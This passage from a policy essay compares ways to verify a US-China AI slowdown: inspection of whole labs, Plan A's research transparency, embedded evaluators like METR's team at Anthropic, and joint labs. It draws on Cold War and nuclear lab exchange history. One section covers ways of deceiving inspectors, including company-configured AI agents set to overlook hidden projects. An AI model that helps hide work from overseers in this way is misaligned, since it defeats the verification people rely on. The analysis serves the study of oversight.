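The plan's central rule is called total research transparency. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could see roughly what an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. A government that disliked what it saw could raise the matter and perhaps negotiate a ban. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the rule would apply to the data centres that train frontier models,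 while those that serve customers would remain private.

A false account would face more scrutiny under Plan A than under whole-lab inspection. If a company published code that produced a weaker model than the one it was selling, researchers anywhere could discover the mismatch by repeating the work. But they could check only what the company had published, so the two countries would still need to account for its chips and send inspectors to find any work it had left out.

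Plan A sets few rules in advance about which research to forbid. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a forum discussion of the plan, one of its creators describes it as "relatively structureless" and expects countries to handle disputes case by case. He still considers that much better than the present situation. Observers would have a less precise job than under whole-lab inspection, because they would often be reporting work that worried their government, with no agreed rule for deciding whether it was a violation.

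A commenter in another discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario suggested nearly the opposite. Chinese officials and researchers would be "a constant presence in US AI labs, and vice versa", but only people with security clearance could learn about advanced research, and sharing it more widely would be a serious crime. The commenter wanted to slow the spread of new ideas. Plan A includes no such permanent exchange of officials.

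### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the American AI company Anthropic, calls on every frontier company to give a team of private outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff.

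This is the only one of these designs that companies have begun to try. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, by mid-October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They could use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

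OpenAI agreed to a more limited pilot with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

A separate METR review of Anthropic shows what inside access can reveal. METR concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A rival government would want to know that, and outsiders could not easily have worked it out from published models. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, partly because it might have helped others to speed up. Sam McCandlish, an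 Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate, later step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restricting chip sales to China and strengthening protection against model theft. He did not design embedded evaluators to reassure China, so Beijing would learn only what the evaluators published. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs talks between governments and AI laboratories, calls the proposal a strong baseline but says it cannot come from a single company. He wants governments to add verification against covert development.

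### A joint laboratory or a halt

Instead of inspecting each other's companies, the United States and China could do some of their most sensitive research in a joint laboratory. Researchers who shared code and equipment every day would know that laboratory better than any inspector could, but they would not see what their colleagues' government was doing elsewhere. A joint laboratory would therefore work better as a confidence-building measure than as verification. It might also help a covert programme, since researchers could take home what they had learned.

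The two countries could also agree to ban developing superintelligence until they knew how to build it safely, and to bring existing AI chips under monitoring in stages. Inspectors in the companies would then have fewer fine judgements to make, because almost any very large training run would be a violation. But a ban would also make a secret project more rewarding, because the only state still working on superintelligence could gain a long lead.

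| Design | Who would have access | What they could see | Who would learn the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Inspectors from the rival state | Messages, logs, code, compute records, staff and hardware | The rival government |
| Plan A | In principle, anyone | Research at data centres that train frontier models | Everyone |
| Embedded evaluators | Private specialists whom the company accepts | Much of what the company's own risk staff see | The company, and the public after redactions |
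| Joint laboratory | Researchers from both states | The work they do together | Both governments |

### Would inspectors steal secrets?

A whole-lab inspector would see almost everything a competitor might want, including failed experiments. AI Frontiers argues that rivals can already steal most of this information. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign state can bribe them, hack the network or hide spyware in the hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also found that American AI infrastructure is highly exposed to espionage, partly because data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components.

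This reply is only partly convincing, because the host will care about how much more it would lose. If spies already obtain 60% of a company's valuable secrets and inspectors would raise that to 95%, inspection would expose another 35% of them. Inspectors would also get the material sooner and could ask the engineers to explain it. If the spies already had 90%, inspection would expose only another 5%, but a rival with such good spies would probably hear about a large forbidden project anyway and have less need of inspectors.

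The reply would also weaken if companies improved their security, as Amodei wants them to. Anthropic is already careful with evaluators it chose itself. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds its model architecture from METR's team for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share parts if the need is great enough. A company that hesitates to show its architecture to an American nonprofit would presumably resist showing it to Chinese officials.

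Plan A deals with theft by making the research public, which leaves much less to steal. A company would lose the commercial advantage of its methods, and a leading country would give up more than a trailing one.

### Work outside the inspected companies

A government could move a forbidden project out of the companies. The usual answer is chip accounting, which compares the number of chips sold with the number found. AI Frontiers would require the main chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records, and would use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Plan A would send new chips only to licensed customers and have both American and Chinese auditors check the suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

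The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. At the speed assumed earlier, 300,000 chips could do 10²⁷ operations in about 96 days if one project collected and connected them all. That is unlikely, since missing chips probably belong to many owners in several countries, but a government with a tenth of them could finish the same run in under three years. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the estimate of missing chips remains substantially uncertain and that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

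Inspectors at the companies might get other hints of a project elsewhere. If 20 senior researchers left within a few months for jobs they wouldn't discuss, their former colleagues would notice, and an observer who ate lunch with those colleagues might hear about it. Such evidence will probably become scarcer. Amodei says that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so a covert project may come to need fewer people whose departure could be noticed or who might talk.

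Chip accounting is also of little use against a project like the targeting cell described earlier. The army could openly declare its few hundred chips, and the accounts would balance without showing what the chips were used for.

### Shared knowledge and later cheating

Openness could make an agreement less stable if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. A participant in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario objected that if Chinese and American officials were always in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a discovery. Each could then use it in secret, with more compute and knowledge than any private group.

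If a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations and a discovery makes training 100 times more efficient, the 300,000 missing chips could train it in about 23 hours instead of 96 days. A deal that had been safe because there were too few hidden chips would become unsafe, and inspectors would have helped to spread the discovery.

The participant thought the agreement could survive only if both governments were so worried about losing control of AI that neither would run the system, even knowing the other could do so unnoticed. That condition is much harder to meet than agreeing to a slowdown that each side can check. The commenter who proposed the exchange of officials accepted that the outcome would probably still be disastrous, but thought keeping discoveries from the public would at least gain time.

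Plan A would spread a discovery even further, since everyone could read about it. Its supporters in the discussion pointed out that the plan also tries to slow improvements in algorithms, so that progress comes mostly from adding compute, which is easier to monitor. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a discovery can come from a small group that no inspector is watching. Secrecy would also be risky, because if only one government knew about the discovery, the other could not prepare, and the suspicion that a rival had such a secret might restart the race.

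### Deceiving, capturing and expelling inspectors

A company could mislead inspectors by giving them more than they can read. If 4,000 employees each sent 50 messages a day, reading them all at five seconds a message would take about 278 hours. Six inspectors working eight hours each would get through about a sixth of them, even if they did nothing else. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

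AI agents could do much of the reading. If they passed on 1% of the messages, the inspectors could read those in less than three hours a day. But the company might have set up its own agents to overlook certain projects, and an outside agent would need access to everything the company wanted to protect. Inspectors would at least have to test any agent they used on invented violations before relying on it.

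Deception would be harder to sustain in a company with many resident inspectors than it was during the short visits to Soviet institutes in 1991, and even then staff and officials contradicted each other. A hidden project would have to stay out of casual conversation and out of the records of chips, money and staff time. A small project could do so, particularly if its members used separate equipment and the host government helped to protect it.

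Another danger is capture, in which evaluators come to depend on the company they are supposed to check. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. METR's right to publish without a veto is some protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could leave companies less freedom to set the terms.

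Inspectors from a rival state would be less likely to go easy on a company for the sake of a contract. They might instead exaggerate what they found, or look for secrets unrelated to the agreement. The host's security service would also have a strong reason to recruit them.

The host could expel inspectors, just as it can expel an attaché. Expulsion would give the other country a clear warning, but perhaps little time to act. A company with a million chips could do 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. AI Frontiers suggests that the other country could respond with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks that corrupt training runs. Plan A would prepare for a breakdown partly through kill switches that let each country destroy chips the other had acquired since the deal.

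These threats might discourage a host from expelling inspectors, but they also give it a reason to refuse inspection in the first place, because people who have spent a year reading a company's code and walking through its data centres would know a great deal about how to sabotage them. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which the access that satisfies one side leaves the other too exposed. AI Frontiers expects the threat of sabotage to push the two countries towards a deal, because either would struggle to protect its projects if it refused inspection, and both would fear a spiral of retaliation. That argument is weaker if the inspectors would make sabotage easier.

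### Whom the governments would have to trust

An advantage of whole-lab inspection is that each government would receive reports from its own inspectors, so it wouldn't have to believe its rival or an international agency. Other countries would still have to decide whether to believe an American or Chinese accusation, and each side could dismiss the other's inspectors as spies.

With embedded evaluators, a foreign government would have to trust the evaluators, their arrangement with the company and the redactions. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, for example, Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A suspicious defence ministry would probably focus on what was missing, even if a friendlier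 reader found that disclosure reassuring.

Many governments could share an international inspection body, but they would need to check its staff, computers and funding. They would also need to know that it kept secrets, which was a serious problem for the UN inspectors in Iraq. Publishing everything, as Plan A proposes, would require less trust because outsiders could repeat the work, though they would still depend on whoever certified that nothing was missing.

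The political conditions for inspections are poor. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei had called for in September, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development. An inspection body that grew out of an American company's proposal would have to overcome that impression in Beijing.

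### Companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies

Inspectors with access to the whole lab could establish with fair confidence whether a company was secretly training a much larger model than it had declared, letting AI agents run research without supervision, or using a supposedly medical project to teach a model something else. They could probably also find out whether its staff were building a military product, since that work would show up in code, meetings and invoices.

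Inspectors would find it harder to expose a covert project once the company had delivered a model to its government. METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic, and a host would surely insist on a similar exclusion for classified contracts. A rival's inspectors might therefore learn that the defence ministry was a customer without learning what it used the model for. The ministry could adapt the model on its own computers, connect it to a weapon and change the rules for human approval, and even the company's engineers might not know.

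A government could also put a military laboratory next door to an AI company, share staff between them, and keep inspectors out of the laboratory by arguing that the two were legally separate, as Russia did at Berdsk and Omutninsk. A good agreement would define a site by its people, networks and chips as well as by its owner.

How much a clean report should reassure a government depends on what the government suspects. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular company is breaking the agreement, and that inspectors would detect this 90% of the time. A clean report lowers its suspicion to about 4%. Now suppose it instead thinks there is a 30% chance of a covert military AI programme somewhere in the country, and that such a programme would have a 30% chance of being inside an inspected company. Inspectors would then have only a 27% chance of detecting the programme, and a clean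 report lowers the government's suspicion to about 24%.

That second figure would be lower if armed forces depended heavily on private companies for their most advanced models. If 70% of possible covert programmes would involve an inspected company closely enough for inspectors to see them, a clean report would reduce suspicion to about 14%. Inspectors are therefore more useful for detecting a secret attempt to build a new frontier model than for detecting secret military use of an existing one, because building a new model would probably require a leading company's people and chips.

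An intelligence agency would be the hardest case. It could rent computing power under another name, use a model that anyone can download and employ only people used to keeping secrets. Plan A would require publication from any data centre that trained frontier models, which might in principle include an agency's own. But it would keep data centres that serve customers private, and an agency that only wanted to run a finished model for cyberattacks or surveillance could use one of those.

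## Why is equal access rarely equal?

Two states can exchange the same number of observers and still learn very different amounts. One may already publish most of what an observer could report, or be so far ahead that its own observers would learn little abroad. An equal exchange can therefore seem unfair to one of the governments. The United States and China argued about this for decades, first over military visits and then over their nuclear laboratories, and they would probably argue about it again over AI.

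### Open and closed societies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and Khrushchev dismissed it as a way of spying.

The terms were the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. A Soviet attaché in Washington could already learn a good deal from newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings, while the Soviet government kept whole cities off its maps. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than it was, and American U-2 spy planes helped to correct this mistake after they began flying over Soviet territory without permission in 1956.

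A similar difference exists in AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), foreign spies would probably find Chinese AI laboratories much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. American laboratories had lax security, and the Chinese authorities face far fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so anyone can examine them.

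If China already learns more by spying, official observers would add more to American knowledge than to Chinese knowledge. Suppose that Chinese spies know 60% of what an observer in the United States could report, and American spies know 20% of what an observer in China could. Observers who raised both figures to 80% would add 20 percentage points for China and 60 for the United States.

### Leaders and followers

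When one side has a technical lead, equal access benefits the other side more, because the side that is behind has more to learn. Suppose that two laboratories know 100 useful techniques between them. They share 60, the leader alone knows 35 and the follower alone knows five. If observers on each side pick up a fifth of what is new to them, the follower gains seven techniques and the leader gains one.

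American nuclear laboratories had this kind of lead over China's. Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests, against 1,054 by the United States. In 1981 a Chinese vice-premier, Fang Yi, asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of China's brightest young scientists abroad for at least a year each. Fang then asked whether Los Alamos would take some, and the laboratory agreed to host them at an accelerator used for unclassified research.

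Hecker thinks China was more interested in how Americans organised research than in the details of particular weapons. China's nuclear weapons academy later built a broad scientific base and opened its own graduate school, as he would expect of people who had studied American institutions. His interpretation points to a difficulty for AI companies, because managed access could not easily hide how a successful laboratory chooses its experiments and how quickly it drops bad ones.

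The two differences can partly cancel out. Observers might tell the United States more about how much China is hiding, and tell China more about how to build better AI. Each government could then reasonably complain that the other had got the better deal.

### Private companies and private premises

Much of the knowledge that AI observers would want belongs to companies. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China and the United States, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to make policy. An official could agree to an exchange and then be unable to answer the visitors' questions.

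The gap may be easier to close in China. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. This could help Beijing deliver any access it promised, but it would also worry American companies, since whatever a Chinese observer learned might reach their competitors.

Despite state control, China was sometimes the more flexible partner. Hecker found in 1994 that the head of China's nuclear weapons academy could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, as long as no foreign officials took part. The American laboratories had to coordinate every contact with a group from six government bodies.

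American law also protects private premises from unreasonable searches. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that challenge inspections, which another state demands when it suspects a violation, require a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses consent. A judge might not accept a foreign government's suspicion as sufficient grounds for a warrant. Even without a court case, Russian visitors got into Pfizer's sites in 1994 only after Vice-President Gore intervened. The United States could avoid some of these problems by making consent to inspection a condition of government contracts or of a licence to run large clusters of AI chips.

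### Expertise, language and missing seats

An observer may not know whom they are talking to. In January 1979 Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. Agnew said his own interest was "defense science". He did not realise that Wang, whose Chinese name was Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb.

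Chinese weapons scientists often knew the other side better than their American counterparts did. At the Beijing institute that modelled nuclear warheads, Hecker met a director who had studied in Berlin and a computing specialist who had spent a year at Yale. An American AI engineer who reads no Chinese would be at a similar disadvantage in a Beijing laboratory, where internal messages and lunch conversations would be in Chinese. Translation software can help with documents, but the host may not allow the observer to bring it in.

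The host can also reduce what visitors learn by keeping them apart from its own people. *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service report last updated in January 2015, notes that Chinese military colleges long taught foreign officers in separate classes and buildings, while American colleges tended to mix them with American officers. A Chinese air force college reportedly began mixing foreign and Chinese officers only in 2009.

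Other governments may have no part in an agreement at all, as East Germany had none in the liaison agreements. An American–Chinese agreement to track AI chips would need records from Taiwan, where TSMC is based, but Beijing would probably object to giving Taiwan's government a formal role. After the Pentagon let three people from Taiwan attend a course at its security studies centre in Honolulu in 2002, the Chinese military stopped sending officers there. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US military later came to see Taiwan's attendance as a convenient excuse for China's withdrawal.

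A country with no advanced AI programme has no laboratories to open to inspection in exchange for access to another country's. It would have to rely on what the two powers chose to publish, even though their AI could affect its security too.

### What American law lets Chinese officers see

In October 1999 the U.S. Congress restricted contacts with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000. The secretary of defence may not authorise a military exchange with the PLA that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. These include nuclear operations, advanced logistics, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations, experiments in new ways of fighting, and access to a Department of Defense laboratory. Another is "other advanced capabilities of the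 Armed Forces", which would easily cover military AI.

Congress exempted search-and-rescue and humanitarian work. It also required the secretary to certify each year whether any contact had broken the rules, and to report what each side expected to gain. The section covers exchanges by the armed forces, so it would not by itself keep Chinese inspectors out of a private AI company.

The law followed complaints that the Clinton administration had been too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* argued that Chinese officers had enjoyed broad access to American warships, exercises and even military manuals. It linked the restrictions to the discovery that China had obtained nuclear weapons technology through espionage.

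In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military*, Zhou Bo (2015), then an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, accuses American officials of applying the law selectively. He writes that they stress the secretary's power to waive the restrictions when they want to learn about China's nuclear, space or cyber forces, but cite the restrictions when China asks to see something they would rather hide. He calls this discriminatory and says that exchanges must be "on equal footing".

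Section 1201 as Congress passed it contains no such waiver, but it lets the secretary judge which exposure is inappropriate. This discretion would allow much of the selectivity that Zhou complains about. He also points out that Chinese officers can use the law to their advantage by refusing to discuss nuclear, space or cyber matters on the grounds that American law treats them as inappropriate.

The law may have mattered less than either side suggested. In 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that no current exchange came close to what the law prohibited. China needed no equivalent law because the PLA could refuse access without one.

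### The quarrel over reciprocity

The Chinese and American militaries both refused requests for access. In 1998 the PLA would not let the head of the US Air Force fly in a Su-27 fighter, and it refused to show the US defence secretary, William Cohen, its national command centre when he asked. It showed him an air defence command centre in Beijing instead, which a former American attaché described as "a hollow shell of a local headquarters". In 1999 the United States refused to let Chinese officers observe training at its main desert base for ground forces and at Red Flag, a large air combat exercise.

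The Pentagon complained in 2003 that since the 1980s China had shown American delegations only "showcase" units and never realistic training. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, disputed this the following year. According to the Congressional Research Service, they counted 51 Chinese military units that Americans had visited from 1993 to 1999, or about seven a year, and 71 American units that Chinese military delegations had visited from 1994 to 1999, or about 12 a year.

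Such a count does not settle the argument, because a visit to a rehearsed display counts the same as a visit to a working headquarters. The records were also poor. When the Department of Defense reported to Congress on its past contacts with China, it acknowledged that its data was incomplete because many documents were missing. The RAND researchers thought the best way to deal with reciprocity was to stop treating it as an issue, and recommended concentrating on educational exchanges.

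American access to China's military improved, with visitors seeing the headquarters of its missile forces in 2005, a Su-27 in 2007 and the aircraft carrier Liaoning in 2014. But China did not let Americans observe its large exercises with Russia in 2005 and 2007, although the United States invited Chinese observers to watch three of its carriers exercise off Guam in 2006. In 2014, four Chinese ships joined an American-led naval exercise near Hawaii by invitation, but China also sent an uninvited spy ship.

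Political disputes often interrupted the visits. The United States limited military contacts with China after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft in 2001, and China suspended some contacts after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010.

### Why Beijing distrusts transparency

In 2011, Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said that Western armed forces regard transparency as the starting point for trust, while the PLA regards trust as a requirement for transparency. Each side was therefore waiting for the other to provide what it wanted first.

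Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that progress in official AI talks will probably depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. She also criticises the Chinese government, which by September 2026 had not publicly set out what it wanted from its renewed AI dialogue with the United States.

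Americans who study the PLA have often put the case for secrecy more bluntly than Chinese officials do. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses said Chinese officers would find it "ludicrous" to expose their strengths and weaknesses to a superpower. Kurt Campbell, a former senior American diplomat, wrote in 2014 that the United States deters by displaying its power, whereas China deters by leaving others uncertain. If he is right, an observer who removes that uncertainty weakens China's deterrent.

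This argument is strongest when the weaker side has little to show. It should have applied less as China's military grew, and Zhou boasts that the PLA no longer depends on American exchanges to improve. Yet some American participants noticed that the PLA valued the contacts less as it became stronger. Weakness may explain some of China's secrecy in the 1990s, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

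### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

Chinese and American weapons scientists began visiting each other well before their governments set up a formal programme. In 1982 Agnew, who had already left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, picked up rock samples and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse.

The rock was valuable because the same explosion shakes the ground more strongly in some rocks than in others, so an analyst who knows the geology can estimate a bomb's power more accurately from distant seismographs. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Americans eventually visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, and what they learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs.

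Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990. Hecker writes that their hosts knew only two were full weapons scientists. The other three worked in intelligence. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit, but the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, refused.

That October Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters at Mianyang. Their hosts talked openly and told them that China wanted to carry out a few more tests before it signed a test ban. The academy was conducting a test at Lop Nur that same week, which seismographs could detect from abroad. Hecker did not know about it, even though he was a guest of the programme's director and was asking the right questions.

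The formal programme dates from July 1994, when the State Department asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific contacts with China (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). Hecker had hoped for wide collaboration in basic science, but Washington, worried about espionage and China's links with Pakistan and North Korea, limited the work mainly to nuclear security, arms control and related subjects. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

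The limits protected American secrets, but they also made the exchange less attractive to the Chinese weapons scientists. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related matters. Meanwhile, the Americans lost the close contact with weapons designers that their earlier visits had given them.

The exchanges stopped after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A Chinese source had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern submarine missile warhead. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a security breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling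 restricted information. Hecker thinks this understated serious breaches of security.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably used it to speed up its own designs rather than to copy American warheads. But the formal exchange programme can hardly have been the source of what the CIA learned in 1995, since its workshops began only in 1996. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, maintains that it had elaborate controls from the beginning. Jeremiah's panel advised the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contacts as well as their risks, but Hecker complains that Washington ignored this advice.

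China then broke off contact with the laboratories. When American officials tried to restart the exchanges, the Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that the general would not give way because many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and the country's weapons scientists felt humiliated when even friends and relatives seemed to think their achievements were stolen.

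Hecker helped to build the programme, so he has reason to defend it. Still, the United States lost one of its few views into China's weapons complex, while China had another partner in Russia's weapons laboratories. China's academy had begun working with them by 1993, and in 2020 the academy's president wrote to them about their continuing cooperation.

### What each side could learn about AI in 2026

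The American lead in AI models has narrowed. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock in 2026 at how close Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had come to the best American models. The United States still has much more computing power, and in November it moved to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. An exchange between AI laboratories would therefore be less one-sided than the nuclear exchanges of 1994, but the two governments would still be looking for different things.

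| | American observers in Chinese laboratories | Chinese observers in American laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| What they could learn | How many chips the companies have, where the chips came from and how closely the companies work with the PLA | How near the companies are to much more capable AI, and how they use their larger supply of chips |
| What the host could lose | Secrecy about shortages, suppliers and ways of using scarce chips efficiently | Training methods, unpublished model designs and details of security |
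| What the host could gain | Fewer false accusations about commercial projects | Less fear in Beijing of a sudden American breakthrough |

Chinese companies would also have to consider the risk of sanctions. Washington has debated whether some of them copied abilities from American models by distillation, training one model on another's answers. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. An American observer sent to look for military work might instead find evidence of distillation or smuggled chips. China would probably want a promise that the United States would not use such findings to justify trade penalties, but it might not trust that promise.

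American companies have more to fear from theft than Chinese ones. The leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret, while American engineers can already learn a good deal from published Chinese models. But as Chinese laboratories catch up, they will have more techniques worth stealing, and China may become as protective as the United States is now.

### Possible remedies

Governments can trade different kinds of access. In the US-China nuclear exchanges, Americans learned about Chinese sites and test geology, and in return shared how to guard and account for nuclear material. This worked for a time because each side got something it lacked, but the arrangement was fragile. China also wanted to visit the Nevada test site and do more basic science, and the United States refused both.

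Equal quotas, such as those in the Vienna Document, are easy to negotiate but can produce very unequal coverage. If one country has 100 large data centres and the other has 20, five inspections a year reach 5% of the sites in the first and 25% in the second. Setting the quota at a tenth of the sites would mean ten inspections in the first and two in the second. The second country would have to declare all its sites, and the first would have to explain to its legislators why it was admitting five times as many inspectors.

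The two sides could begin with less sensitive subjects and widen access later. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang suggested restarting the laboratory exchanges this way, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, limited cooperation between American specialists and China's civilian institutes had improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But the weapons scientists mostly did not take part, so this cooperation did not lead to the harder steps.

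Mixed teams let every participant see the same things. In September 2007 American, Russian and Chinese experts visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex together, and Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him it was the only time their specialists had seen the country's nuclear facilities. Such visits are harder to arrange when the inspecting states are also the hosts, as the United States and China would be in AI. Using a neutral third party would at least keep one side's engineers out of the other's laboratories. Xiao recommends holding technical meetings in third countries, where experts can disagree without worrying about later trouble with travel or politics. These meetings would help experts compare methods, but would not let them check a laboratory.

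A government can also disclose information without waiting for the other side to do the same. This avoids disputes over reciprocity and helps countries that have nothing to trade. China's published models are a partial example, though publishing them does not show what the PLA does with them. However, rivals can learn from whatever a leading country publishes. The United States openly described how it maintained its nuclear weapons without testing, and Hecker believes that China chose to follow the same approach.

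### An unequal exchange that both sides could accept

Suppose that state A is somewhat ahead of state B in AI, has more chips and keeps its best models secret. A mainly fears that B is hiding a military programme, and B mainly fears that A will suddenly pull far ahead. Each side uses the same scale to score what it would gain and lose.

A and B first consider placing ten observers in each other's leading laboratory. B would gain 25 points, partly from what its engineers would learn, and lose 10, leaving it 15 points better off. A would gain 12 points of reassurance but lose 30 points' worth of secrets, leaving it 18 points worse off, so it refuses even though the terms are identical.

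A and B then negotiate separate tasks for their observers. B lets ten observers from A count chips at its largest data centres, so A gains 14 points and B loses eight. A agrees to give notice of its largest training runs, and three observers from B check the notices against chip counts, usage logs and electricity records, without seeing the models. B gains 11 points from this and A loses five. Overall, A is nine points better off and B is three points better off.

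B may still feel it has done badly, because it admits more than three times as many observers as A and gains less. A could also offer to train B to protect AI models from criminals, which would give B four points and take one from A. A's net gain would then be eight points and B's seven.

The deal depends on B's observers keeping to their task. If they learned enough about A's methods to raise A's loss from five points to 15, A would be two points worse off and would do better to withdraw. Real governments could not agree on the scores, because each would have reason to exaggerate what it was giving up. They would also have to defend the bargain at home. After General Qian's experience, B might insist that A say publicly, before any observers arrived, that both countries would benefit.

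## What have governments agreed to reveal about military AI?

Governments have agreed to reveal very little about military AI, and none of the main international texts lets one state send observers to another. Most call for responsible behaviour but let each state decide what to publish. The United States and China have also made some promises to each other since 2024, but they have agreed to exchange information only about accidents and risks, not about their military programmes.

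| Measure | States taking part | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews of new weapons, 1977 | Parties to Additional Protocol I, including China but not the United States | Nothing |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60, including the United States but not China | "Appropriate information" about how they carry it out |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Any UN member | Nothing, though members may submit their views |
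| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35, without the United States or China | Nothing compulsory |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | United States and China | Nothing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Alerts about incidents that neither side has publicly defined |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China | Nothing |

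### National policies and weapons reviews

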